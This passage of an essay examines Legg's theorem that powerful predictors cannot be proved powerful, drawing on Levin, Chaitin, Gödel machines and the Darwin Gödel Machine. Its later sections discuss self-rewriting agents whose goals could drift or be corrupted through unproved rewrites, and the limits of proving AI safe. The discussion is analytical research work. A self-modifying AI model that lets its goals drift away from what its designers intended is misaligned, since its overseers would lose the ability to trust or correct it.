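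The test sequences are also hard to generate. Testing a predictor on every sequence in C_n requires computing them all, and those that require long predictors are so slow to compute that a real test could include at best their opening symbols. A short predictor provably learns all the faster sequences eventually, so success on them would not be a good reason to think that a program belonged to P_n.

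Trials can measure a predictor's average performance on one kind of data, which engineers care about. If a predictor succeeds on all of 1,000 test problems drawn at random from some source, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of the problems from that source. This still allows failures that membership of P_n rules out.

### Whether the world can supply the missing bits

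Real laboratories also read instruments and documents, so the bits that their programs lack might come from outside. Levin argues that they cannot.

The argument uses mutual information, the number of bits saved by describing two strings together instead of separately: I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y). Two copies of a record of a million coin tosses share about a million bits, and two independent records share almost none. Levin proved that computation cannot increase the information a string contains about a fixed target. Random processes can increase it only by luck, and the chance of gaining k bits is about 2^(−k).

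Levin then proposes a principle about the physical world, the Independence Postulate. Let X be a sequence defined by a mathematical statement of d bits, and let Y be a sequence that can be located in the physical world with k bits of instructions, such as a web address. Under the postulate, their mutual information I(X : Y) is less than k + d + c for some small constant c. X and Y may each be enormously complex, but they share little information.

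Levin argues against a hope that Gödel expressed in 1961. Gödel thought that new axioms would keep becoming evident to mathematicians, in a way no machine could imitate, and that every clear yes-or-no question might be solvable this way. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) concludes from the postulate that an entire mathematical library contains a negligible amount of information about the full list of arithmetical truths.

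Physical addresses cannot be very long. *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023) puts the width of the observable universe at 8.8 × 10^26 metres and the smallest possible transistor at 2 × 10^(−9) metres. On those figures, 355 bits are enough to specify any transistor-sized place in the observable universe. About 200 more bits are enough to specify any moment since the Big Bang to within 10^(−43) seconds.

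The bound for randomised search means that Levin's postulate applies to predictors. A table recording whether each program up to some great length belongs to P_n would be huge, but it has a short definition. A program generated at random belongs to P_n with a probability of at most about 2^(−n), so anyone with the table can ignore all the other programs and describe a member in about n fewer bits than they could without it. Every member listed in the table therefore has about n bits of mutual information with it. If Levin is right, a member of P_n can exist only at an address about n bits long, and the universe has no such addresses once n is much above 555 plus the fixed overheads. For n = 1,000,000, the universe would then contain no member for an experiment to find.

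To support the postulate, Levin notes that science explains complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, which are either deterministic or random. Neither kind can create information about a mathematical target. A process that did create such information would have to be elementary, with no further explanation. Levin cannot rule out such a process and calls the postulate unprovable, like the principle that nobody can generate power from uniform heat. Anyone who rejects the postulate can still hope that experiment will reach P_n for large n, but only through a physical source of uncomputable information. Ordinary success in the laboratory is no evidence that such a source exists.

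He also jokes that the lack of information about arithmetic matters little, because the truths of arithmetic contain so little information about the stock market. The serious point is that predicting prices or the weather requires information about prices or the weather, and instruments supply plenty of it.

### Evolution with a perfect judge

Biological evolution might seem a counterexample, since mutation and selection produced brains without proving anything. Chaitin (2010), in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, offers a model in which random mutation does remarkably well. The organism is a program that prints a whole number, and the larger the number, the fitter the organism. A mutation is also a program, which takes the organism as input and outputs a changed one. A mutation of m bits occurs with probability 2^(−m), and the mutant replaces the current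 organism if it is fitter.

Chaitin measures progress by how many mutations the organism needs to reach roughly the largest number that any program of N bits can print. This takes about 2^N mutations if every attempt starts from scratch, and about N if a designer chooses the mutations in the best order Chaitin knows. Random mutations that build on earlier successes need at most about N² times a factor slightly larger than log N. For N = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10^301 mutations from scratch, 1,000 by design and about ten million by cumulative evolution.

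The fast rates come from a number called Ω, the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses halts. Its first N binary digits determine whether each program of up to N bits halts. An organism can store a lower bound on Ω and print a number that grows as the bound improves, and mutation number k adds 2^(−k) to the bound. Suppose Ω begins 0.1011 in binary and the bound starts at 0. Adding ½ gives 0.1, which is below Ω, so the mutant halts and survives. Adding ¼ gives 0.11, which is above Ω, so the mutant runs forever and the model rejects it. The bound stays at 0.1, and adding ⅛ and then 1/16 gives 0.101 and 0.1011. Both of those mutants survive. Mutation k takes only about log₂ k bits to specify, so chance produces it after somewhat more than k attempts, and summing these waiting times for k = 1 to N gives roughly N².

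No program can tell in general which mutants run forever, so Chaitin gives the task of rejecting them to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about halting. In this scheme each answer reveals one digit of Ω, so the information that the organisms accumulate comes from the oracle. Without it, the model is an ordinary randomised search, and the chance of obtaining N digits of Ω is back to about 2^(−N). The digits of Ω would not directly give h either, because they determine only which programs halt.

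Chaitin acknowledges that the organisms' inspiration comes from the oracle, and he calls the use of a second oracle to remove mutations that never finish "questionable". He describes the work as a sketch of a possible direction, and he had not proved that random evolution must be slower than design.

Later writers disagree about the value of Chaitin's model. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) concedes that the system requires a solution to the halting problem and may look unnatural. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) reports experiments with Chaitin's kind of mutation on synthetic and biological examples. According to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), a sympathetic account, experiments found that such mutations speed up adaptation compared with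 uniformly random changes. Those experiments ran on ordinary computers without an oracle, so they support the choice of mutations but not the N² rate. Siedliński (2017), in *Turing Machines and Evolution. A Critique of Gregory Chaitin’s Metabiology*, rejects the model as biology because it reduces evolution to genes and oversimplifies the rest.

The assumption of a perfect judge is the one that matters for Legg's argument. Selection works quickly when something reliably recognises an improvement, but nothing reliably recognises whether a predictor belongs to P_n.

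### Experiment in mathematics

Chaitin has also argued for decades that mathematicians should work more like physicists. In *Thoughts on the Riemann Hypothesis* (2003), he proposed that they adopt unproved statements as axioms when computation supports them and many useful results follow. His two best candidates were the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, and the statement that P is different from NP. Most mathematicians replied that they simply had to work harder to find proofs, but Chaitin objected that the proofs might not exist.

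Chaitin also discusses a famous warning against relying on computation. Gauss conjectured that the logarithmic integral always exceeds the number of primes up to x, and this held for every x anyone had checked. J. E. Littlewood then proved that it must fail somewhere, without finding an example, and Stanley Skewes showed only that the first failure comes before about 10^(10^(10^34)). Chaitin does not think this discredits computational evidence in general.

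In November 2026, one of Chaitin's two candidates, the Riemann hypothesis, turned out to need no new axiom. Levent Alpöge released a proof written in Lean, which he had found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The computational evidence had pointed to the truth, but Chaitin was wrong to suspect that no proof existed.

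The Lean proof also bears on Legg's more modest reason for expecting experiment to take over, that very complex theories are difficult to work with. The proof is about 17 million lines long. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses in place of parts of the proof. A machine can evidently check, and help to find, arguments far too long for a person to follow unaided. The complexity of a theory therefore need not end mathematical analysis, although machine help cannot overcome the unprovability theorem.

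The Riemann hypothesis is also better suited to experiment than p ∈ P_n is. If the hypothesis were false, a computation could confirm that a particular zero of the zeta function was in the wrong place. Chaitin notes that proving the hypothesis undecidable would therefore prove it true. If p ∈ P_n is false, there may be no counterexample that a computation could confirm, so a long run of favourable tests is much weaker evidence for p ∈ P_n.

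Critics have mostly attacked Chaitin's explanation of why proof has limits. In *Exploring Randomness and The Unknowable*, a review of two of Chaitin's books, Raatikainen (2001) points out that a huge, irregular list of facts of the form n < n + 1 is very complex, yet proves less than the one-line axiom that x < x + 1 for all x. Chaitin had also described the digits of Ω as true for no reason. Raatikainen replies that the reason is that certain programs halt and others do not. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem*, examines whether newer results by Bienvenu and colleagues could rescue Chaitin's claims. These objections weaken the argument that mathematicians need new axioms, but they do not affect the ordinary practice of computing examples and forming conjectures.

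### How readers have used the theorem

People on both sides of online debates about AI have quoted Legg's sentence about experimental science. One side cites it against the idea that Solomonoff's method could guide the construction of intelligent machines. It argues that hopes for the method look like wishful thinking if no elegant computable version exists and mathematics can't discover the powerful ones. The other side accepts all the theorems but replies that Legg shows only that a sufficiently comprehensive predictor must be large. A large program may still consist of a simple learning rule and a lot of stored information. This reply is a fair reading of the lower bound, but it doesn't address the unprovability theorem.

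Another dispute is partly about the word "experimental". One participant held that intelligence comes from trying things out in the world, not from introspection, and quoted Legg in support. Someone replied that a virtual world with a good scoring function would be enough, so building AI is essentially a mathematical problem. But Legg's sentence is about how people find algorithms, not how a finished system must learn about its surroundings. The reply also has a weakness if the goal is a member of P_n. Everything in a virtual world follows from the simulator's code, its starting data and the agent's actions, so it cannot supply the missing bits, however varied it looks.

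Another discussion, in 2025, was about how simple, general and effective learning algorithms could exist despite the theorem. One suggestion was that the world may be simple, so any limit should depend on the world's complexity and not on the agent's view of it. The reply was that a real agent has limited sensors and must work out where in the world it is, which can make its observations more complex than the laws of physics. Both points are about the complexity of a single stream of observations, but Legg's lower bound applies only to predictors that learn every sequence in C_n. So the theorem does not rule out a simple algorithm that does well in the actual world, whichever side is right.

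### Believing without proving or testing

Researchers can arrive at an algorithm without proof or experiment, by using analogies, rough calculations and conjectures. The argument that the machine Antihydra runs forever relies on this kind of reasoning, and it is persuasive although it is not a proof. A theorist could design a predictor on similar grounds and have good reason to trust it before testing it.

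Ordinary probability theory does not allow such partial trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that a reasoner whose probabilities respect the basic rules of logic cannot be uncertain about logical facts, even the many that nobody has worked out. *Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a computable alternative, an algorithm that gives every statement in a language such as that of Peano arithmetic a probability and revises these probabilities over time.

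The probabilities work like prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. Roughly, they must be set so that no trader who uses a polynomial-time strategy and can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. If true statements follow a pattern that such a trader could exploit, the prices have to adjust to it, often long before anyone could check the statements one by one. Where no usable pattern exists, the algorithm uses frequencies instead. If one statement in ten on a long, random-looking list is true, it learns to give each a probability of about 10 per cent.

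Such an algorithm, called a logical inductor, can therefore assign a probability to p ∈ P_n even where no proof exists. It could also assign sensible probabilities to more modest claims, such as that a new method will learn a particular class of sequences. But for large n it cannot identify a member of P_n. Suppose it runs for a number of steps that a short program can calculate from n, and its probabilities for the possible values of h are then rescaled to add up to 1. A program could choose a value at random according to those probabilities and build it into a predictor. This is a randomised search, so the probability on the correct value can be at most about 2^(−n), apart from the same constant and power of n as before. Treating every number from 0 to 2^(n+1) − 1 as equally likely would do almost as well.

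## Programs that rewrite themselves only on proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is better than continuing with the code as it is. People can have good reason to adopt an algorithm without a proof that it works, but this program always needs a proof, so any limit on what it can prove also limits how it can improve itself. Legg wrote that his theorem restricts the mathematical analysis of intelligent systems in general, and that restriction should affect the Gödel machine more than any other design.

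### How a Gödel machine works

The initial software has two parts that run side by side. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. The machine's goal is a utility function u, for example the expected total reward over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where s is the content of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its surroundings, r(t) is the reward at the present step t, and T is the last step of its life. E stands for the average over the ways the surroundings might behave, given s and Env.

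The proof searcher reasons from axioms stored in the machine. They describe:

- how the hardware changes the memory from one step to the next;
- what the memory contained at the start, including the full text of the software;
- which inputs count as rewards, and what each action costs;
- what the designer knows about the surroundings, such as a set of possible probability distributions;
- the utility function, together with the usual rules of arithmetic and probability.

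The software can contain a description of itself without circularity because a program can print its own text. The search for a rewrite then goes as follows:

1. The searcher runs small programs that write proofs line by line. Each new line must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of inference, or record something the machine has just read from its own memory. An invalid step therefore cannot get in.
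2. One of these programs also writes a candidate rewrite, called the switchprog.
3. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem. This is a statement that, at a given time t₁, the utility of running the switchprog is higher than the utility of continuing with the present code.
4. If it is, and t₁ has not passed, the machine waits until t₁ and hands control to the switchprog, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

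Continuing with the present code includes continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite has an expected reward of 100, and the present code would bring 60 if it never changed. If further searching would lead to a rewrite worth 120, after allowing for the time lost, then continuing is worth 120 and the target theorem for the first rewrite is false. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine makes "globally optimal", meaning that starting it now is better than waiting for an alternative.

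His proof assumes that the axioms are consistent, but like Legg's, it requires them to be sound. A machine with a consistent but false axiom about its surroundings could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful, and would then carry it out.

The searcher divides its time among the proof-writing programs according to a starting probability, which is lower for longer programs. In phase i, each program with probability P of at least 2^(−i) gets 2^i × P steps. A program with a probability of 1/1,024 gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. The total search time is at most a constant multiple of the time the best proof-writing program needs, but the constant is roughly 1/P, or about 10^30 for a program with a probability of 2^(−100). The machine can avoid such a delay only by finding a proof that a different search method is better.

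Marcus Hutter's AIXItl is an earlier design that also depends on proof search. It is a computable version of his AIXI, which extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action by choosing the actions with the highest predicted reward. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. Each program proposes an action and estimates its own future reward. As Schmidhuber describes it, the system first goes through all proofs up to a length L and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate. Before each action, it runs all of these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. If L is 1,000 bits, the first stage takes on the order of 10^304 steps, and if l is 100, the system may have to run 10^30 programs before each action. If rewards are never negative, a strong program can pass the test without a proof of its strength by estimating its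 reward at zero, which is provably not too high. But the system will then choose any program with a provable estimate above zero instead, so the system gains nothing from strength that it cannot prove.

### A goal the machine can never prove it has reached

Suppose a Gödel machine receives a utility of 1 if the predictor it finally installs is in P_n and 0 otherwise. A proof that installing q is better than continuing to search would also prove that q ∈ P_n, because the only utility above 0 is 1. By Legg's theorem, no such proof can be derived from the machine's axioms when n is above their limit m, so the machine would search forever and never rewrite itself.

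Schmidhuber also describes a more permissive version, which rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the change does no harm. This machine can do a lot without proving that any particular program is in P_n. For example, it can replace p with q after proving "if p is in P_n, then so is q", even if neither half is provable by itself.

Such a q is simple to construct. Let p be the current predictor and r a predictor that always guesses the opposite of p. After each bit, q counts the errors that p and r would have made so far and copies the one with fewer, choosing p if they are tied. If p learns a sequence, r is wrong on it from some point on, so q eventually follows p permanently and learns the sequence too. On the sequence that makes p wrong at every step, r is always right, and q follows r from the second guess onwards. So q provably learns everything p learns and at least one more sequence.

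The machine can now repeat the step indefinitely, starting with q in place of p, with a proven gain each time. This still doesn't bring it into P_n for large n. A short routine can carry out a million steps if it contains the number one million, which takes only 20 bits to write. The resulting predictor is therefore only slightly more complex than the first, and the lower bound on the length of powerful predictors excludes it from P_n once n is much larger than its complexity.

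A Gödel machine could also try to obtain the missing information from outside. It can use any input it has read as a premise in a proof, so a million bits of input add a million bits of premises, and its limit m need not stay fixed. But an observation establishes only what the input was. To use a string of input as h, the count of programs of at most n bits that print forever, the machine would also need a true axiom that this string is h. If Levin's Independence Postulate is right, no physical source supplies such a string for a large n.

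### Improvements it can prove

Other goals leave much more room for provable rewrites. Schmidhuber points out that theorems about infinitely many inputs matter little to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events before it stops. If the axioms completely describe a deterministic world and the machine stops at step T, every true target theorem can be proved by calculating the futures with and without the rewrite, step by step, and comparing their rewards. That calculation would take about as long as the machine's lifetime or longer, so the machine needs a shorter proof.

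Sometimes a short proof is easy to find. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with AIXItl as its initial policy, in a world where pressing a lever always brings a reward. A few lines are enough to prove that the machine should interrupt AIXItl's enormous preparations and start pressing the lever. In another example, it is 8:00 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine can prove that leaving now is better than staying, and work out the best route later. It doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of each option in either case.

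Replacing a subroutine with a faster equivalent is another candidate. The machine has to prove that the new code gives the same outputs in fewer steps and that the time saved is worth more than the time spent on the change, but it doesn't have to prove that the outputs are good. A predictor could therefore become a thousand times faster through proven rewrites even if no one could prove which sequences it learns.

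It can be hard for the machine to justify speeding up its own proof searcher. A faster searcher makes later rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are improvements. The machine cannot establish this by arguing that it will have proved each rewrite to be an improvement before making it. That argument assumes that whatever the machine proves is true, and by a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, a formal system F with enough arithmetic can prove "if F proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it already proves. Over a finite life, the machine could examine every proof its successor would have time to find and confirm the conclusions one by one, but this would take longer than the search it wanted to shorten. Schmidhuber notes that a proof of a target theorem automatically covers all later rewrites that depend on the present one. This is correct once the machine has such a proof,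 but Löb's theorem explains why one may be hard to get.

Schmidhuber concedes the general point about incompleteness. Even with unlimited computing power, he writes, a Gödel machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove, and one can construct surroundings and goals for which it will never prove a target theorem. A realistic machine will also miss the improvements it cannot prove in the time and memory available. He thinks this should not worry anyone, because if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". Legg disagrees. According to the experimental claim, people can still try the rewrite and see whether it helps.

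### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that rewrites its own code and tests its changes instead of proving that they help. Their reason was practical and had little to do with Gödel. The system works on coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools for reading, writing and running code. Nobody has axioms from which to derive whether a new tool will help such an agent. That depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and a testing tool that suits one agent may confuse another.

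The system starts with a single agent that has one tool for running commands and one for editing files. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent examines the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks and proposes a change to its code.
3. The agent makes the change, which produces a new agent.
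4. The new agent attempts the tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The underlying language model never changes, and neither do the rules for choosing agents and keeping the archive. The system can therefore rewrite much less of itself than Schmidhuber's machine could.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of tasks from existing Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. They also gave the best agents a different language model, and tested each agent on the benchmark it had not been developed on.

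| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

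The two main Polyglot results show a weakness of selection by testing. The first agent did equally well on the 50 tasks and on the full set, so the 50 were not noticeably easier, but the best agent scored seven points lower on the full set. When a search compares many agents on the same few tasks, part of the winner's score probably comes from luck or quirks of those tasks. The transfer results are better evidence because the agents were not selected on the new benchmark or with the new model. They show that much of the gain was real, though the gain was small in the transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench.

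The changes were ordinary engineering improvements. The agents learned to view and edit part of a file instead of the whole, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a language model choose the best attempt.

Two comparison runs tested the design by each removing one part of it. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so improvements to later agents did not make them better at improving others. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its newest working version, and a single bad change made all further progress harder. In the full system, the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporary loss, but only after proving that it would lead to a better result later.

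The system has other limits. Some new agents lost the ability to edit code, and the system discarded them. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the resulting agent still scored below the best commercial agents of the time. The design also assumes that agents with higher scores on programming tasks will be better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, repeated selection could make the omission worse with each generation. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change.

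Most later systems can change more of their own program. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure that produces their modifications, and mentions Gödel Agent, a 2024 system with the same ability. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) adds Live-SWE-Agent, which develops new tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The latter takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor with all its descendants, and judges an agent by how productive its clade is. This is closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, in which the value of a rewrite also includes the later improvements it makes possible. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates that value from test results, and none of these four systems requires a proof before it changes its code.

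Designers can also combine proof with testing. In a post to a mailing list on general AI, Michael Wilson, then head of research at the company Bitphase AI, described a hybrid in which designers prove that a system will stay within certain limits and then calculate, partly from experiments, that it will probably behave well inside them. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine built this way might accept a rewrite only with a proof that the new agent cannot reach files outside its own directory, and use the benchmark to test the agent's programming skill.

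### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Wilson still preferred full proof where it was available, because small uncertainties add up when a system rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the system's goals, the goals have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites and about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. The assumption of independence is doubtful. If the danger comes from a single design flaw, a long run of successful rewrites is some evidence that the flaw is absent. Later versions might also repair earlier mistakes. Wilson replied that they can do this only if the system has an accurate description of what its designers intended.

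In a 2006 blog post titled "Unprovability of Friendly AI", Legg sketched an argument that the proof Wilson wanted was impossible. "Friendly" here describes an AI that reliably benefits people. Nintil's *on the possible futility of friendly ai research* reports that the sketch "wasn't solid" in the end. In a commenter's reconstruction there, a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The blog's author replied that the sketch was separate from the theorem in Legg's thesis, so the sketch's failure does not affect the theorem. Nintil used the thesis only as an analogy, to suggest that the first superintelligent system would come from tinkering, without a proof that it was friendly.

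The commenter's main objection was that one can leave the power unproved. A designer could try to prove that a system is safe if it is powerful, or that it is safe whether or not it is powerful. This is possible in at least one case. The predictor built around h has a finite list of copies, one for each possible value of h. None of them contains an instruction to delete a file, so a formal system can easily prove of each copy that it never deletes one. The formal system can also prove that one of the copies belongs to P_n, though for a large n it cannot prove which. That copy is a very powerful predictor with a provable safety property, even though its power is not provable.

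Whether this answers Legg depends on what "friendly" means. If it means that the system never takes certain forbidden actions, a proof of friendliness need not cover its abilities. If it means that the system will bring about good results in every environment up to some level of complexity, the system must predict the effects of its actions in all those environments. A proof of friendliness would then also be a proof of predictive power, and Legg's theorem would be a serious obstacle to it.

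The commenter also questioned whether safety requires proof, since people use laptops without fear even though nobody has proved that a laptop won't burst into flames. Nintil's author agreed that engineers manage without certainty, for example by designing a bridge for one and a half times the expected load, but doubted that a safety margin would work for an intelligent machine, which might change it.

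### Every program and this program

A more common argument against provable safety starts from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, given any program q, we can write a new program that simulates q and deletes a file if the simulation stops. The new program never deletes a file exactly when q runs forever. If a checker could decide for every program whether it ever deletes a file, it would therefore solve the halting problem.

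In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses results of this kind to prove that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems, whether fixed or self-modifying, without ever making an error, without missing any safe system, and in a reasonable time. A designer can still give up one of these three requirements. The obvious choice is to accept missing some safe systems, by using a checker that never approves an unsafe program but rejects many safe ones because it has no proof for them. A programmer whose program is rejected can simplify it and try again.

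*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, made a similar point about a widely reported impossibility argument. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns arbitrary programs, so it does not rule out practical safety work on the particular programs that engineers study.

Legg's theorem is harder to get around than Rice's because it applies to each predictor separately, however carefully someone writes it. Membership of P_n implies high complexity, and no formal system can prove that a program's complexity exceeds a certain fixed level. Most safety properties don't imply high complexity. For example, a program that stops at once never deletes a file, and it is only a few bits long. Legg's argument therefore gives no reason to expect that a particular safe program can't be proved safe, unless the definition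 of safety includes great predictive power.

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argued that a friendliness proof might contain a mistake. It also argued that any working AI would have to stray far from the mathematical ideal it started from, so the proof could describe a system that nobody builds. Proof-checking software largely deals with the first problem. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to make such checking routine. A model that invents a false proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is also small enough for people to verify separately. He thought the hard part would become stating correctly what the program is supposed to do.

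Researchers had produced machine-checked proofs for substantial programs well before language models could help. CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof that compiling a program does not change what the program does, and seL4, an operating system kernel, has a proof that its code meets its specification. Rice's theorem did not prevent either proof, because each project needed a proof for one program, not a method that works for every program.

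Proofs of this kind fall far short of proving general predictive power or good conduct. Suppose someone proves that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input of up to 1,000 bytes. The proof covers far more cases than anyone could test, since there are about 10^2408 inputs of exactly 1,000 bytes. But a predictor that always guesses 0 could meet this standard as easily as one that makes excellent guesses. Such a proof would not establish good conduct either, because software running a language model could be free of memory errors whether the model gave sound or dangerous medical advice.

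## How strong learning methods have actually been found

If people can find powerful learning methods only by experiment, as Legg claims, then the methods that have worked best should have come from trying things out, with any theory coming later. A few documented cases allow a rough check of what people derived in advance, what they settled by trial and what they explained afterwards.

### A rule derived from a statistical principle

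Legg's own work includes one clear case of a learning method derived from theory. He writes in the preface to his thesis that theory can still contribute to new learning techniques, "albeit on a somewhat less grand scale". The chapter after the unprovability theorem gives an example, which Hutter and Legg also published separately as *Temporal Difference Updating without a Learning Rate* (2008).

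The example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Such a program often estimates the value of a state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The standard method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate after each step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s)),

where s is the state the program has just left, s′ is the next state, r is the reward and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. If the step went better than V(s) predicted, the estimate rises. The learning rate α determines how far, and people choose it by trial.

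Hutter and Legg asked which estimates minimise the squared difference between the estimated and actual discounted rewards over all past visits. Setting the derivative to zero makes each estimate an average of the rewards that followed visits to that state. Some of those rewards are still in the future, so they substituted the program's current estimate for the missing part. Rewritten as a step-by-step correction, the result looks like the standard rule with a formula in place of α:

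β = 1/(N(s′) − γE(s′)) × N(s′)/N(s).

Here N counts visits to a state, and E is a similar count in which older visits fade faster. If only the immediate reward matters, γ is 0 and the formula reduces to 1/N(s), which gives the usual running average. The factor N(s′)/N(s) makes an estimate based on few visits move quickly towards one based on many. Hutter and Legg admit that they have no clear intuition for the other factor.

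They then tested the rule on a random walk through 51 states, where they found no fixed α that made the standard method competitive. Letting α shrink with the square root or cube root of time brought the standard method's performance much closer to the new rule's, but only after tuning. In a small grid world with a wind that pushes the agent off course, the new rule ended with higher rewards than Sarsa, a standard method, though each step took about 1.7 times as long.

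This work still involved some trial and error. Legg chose the derivation from Hutter's handwritten notes because it seemed the most promising, and he and Hutter found by experiment how fast the rule should forget old data in changing environments. They had no proof that the rule's estimates converge to the right values. The test worlds were also small enough for the program to keep a separate estimate for every state, which is impossible in most real problems.

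### The transformer and its variants

The transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, has a very different history. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced it, did derive one detail. The network scores how much each word should draw on another by multiplying two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. If the numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the score has variance d, so scores spread out more as the lists get longer. Dividing by √d keeps them on the same scale.

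"Attention Is All You Need" settled most of its design choices by comparing results on translation. Its network compares the words in a sentence with one another and can run several of these comparisons in parallel. With only one at a time, it scored 0.9 points below the best setting on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. With 32, it did worse than with 8 or 16. Two ways of telling the network where each word stood in the sentence gave almost the same results.

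Later changes often came with even less theory. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer tested five variants of one of the Transformer's layers, and all five predicted missing text better than the original. Many large language models now use one of these variants. Shazeer offered no explanation, writing, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." But a change that works in one trial may not help elsewhere. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues retested many published changes and found that most made no meaningful difference.

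Some methods were found by experiment and explained later. The original transformer trained reliably only if the learning rate started near zero and rose over the first few thousand steps. Practitioners found that moving normalisation, which rescales the signal, to the start of each layer made training easier. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, then showed mathematically why. In the original arrangement, the first corrections to the last layers are very large, so a high learning rate at the start makes training unstable.

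### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, its data and the computing used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) obtained theirs by fitting curves to the results of training runs. They measured performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They found that loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, with an exponent of about 0.076. If data is plentiful, having ten times as many parameters lowers the loss by about 16 per cent.

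The fits in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) implied that a developer with ten times as much computing should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should each grow about 3.2 times. They checked this by training a 70-billion-parameter model, which outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model trained with about the same amount of computing.

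It took more experiments to find out why the two studies disagreed. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found that the causes were an error in counting the last layer's computation, a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and settings that the earlier team had not adjusted to each model's size. The way the earlier team lowered the learning rate during training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, hardly mattered.

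Theorists have since derived power laws from assumptions about data. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) predict an exponent of about 4/d if the data effectively vary in d dimensions. This may explain the curve's shape, but researchers still have to measure d.

### Learning rates from infinite-width theory

Developers can train their largest models only once or twice, so they cannot find a good learning rate by trying hundreds at full size. A rate that works on a small network usually fails on a large one. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out a correction by studying networks with infinitely wide layers.

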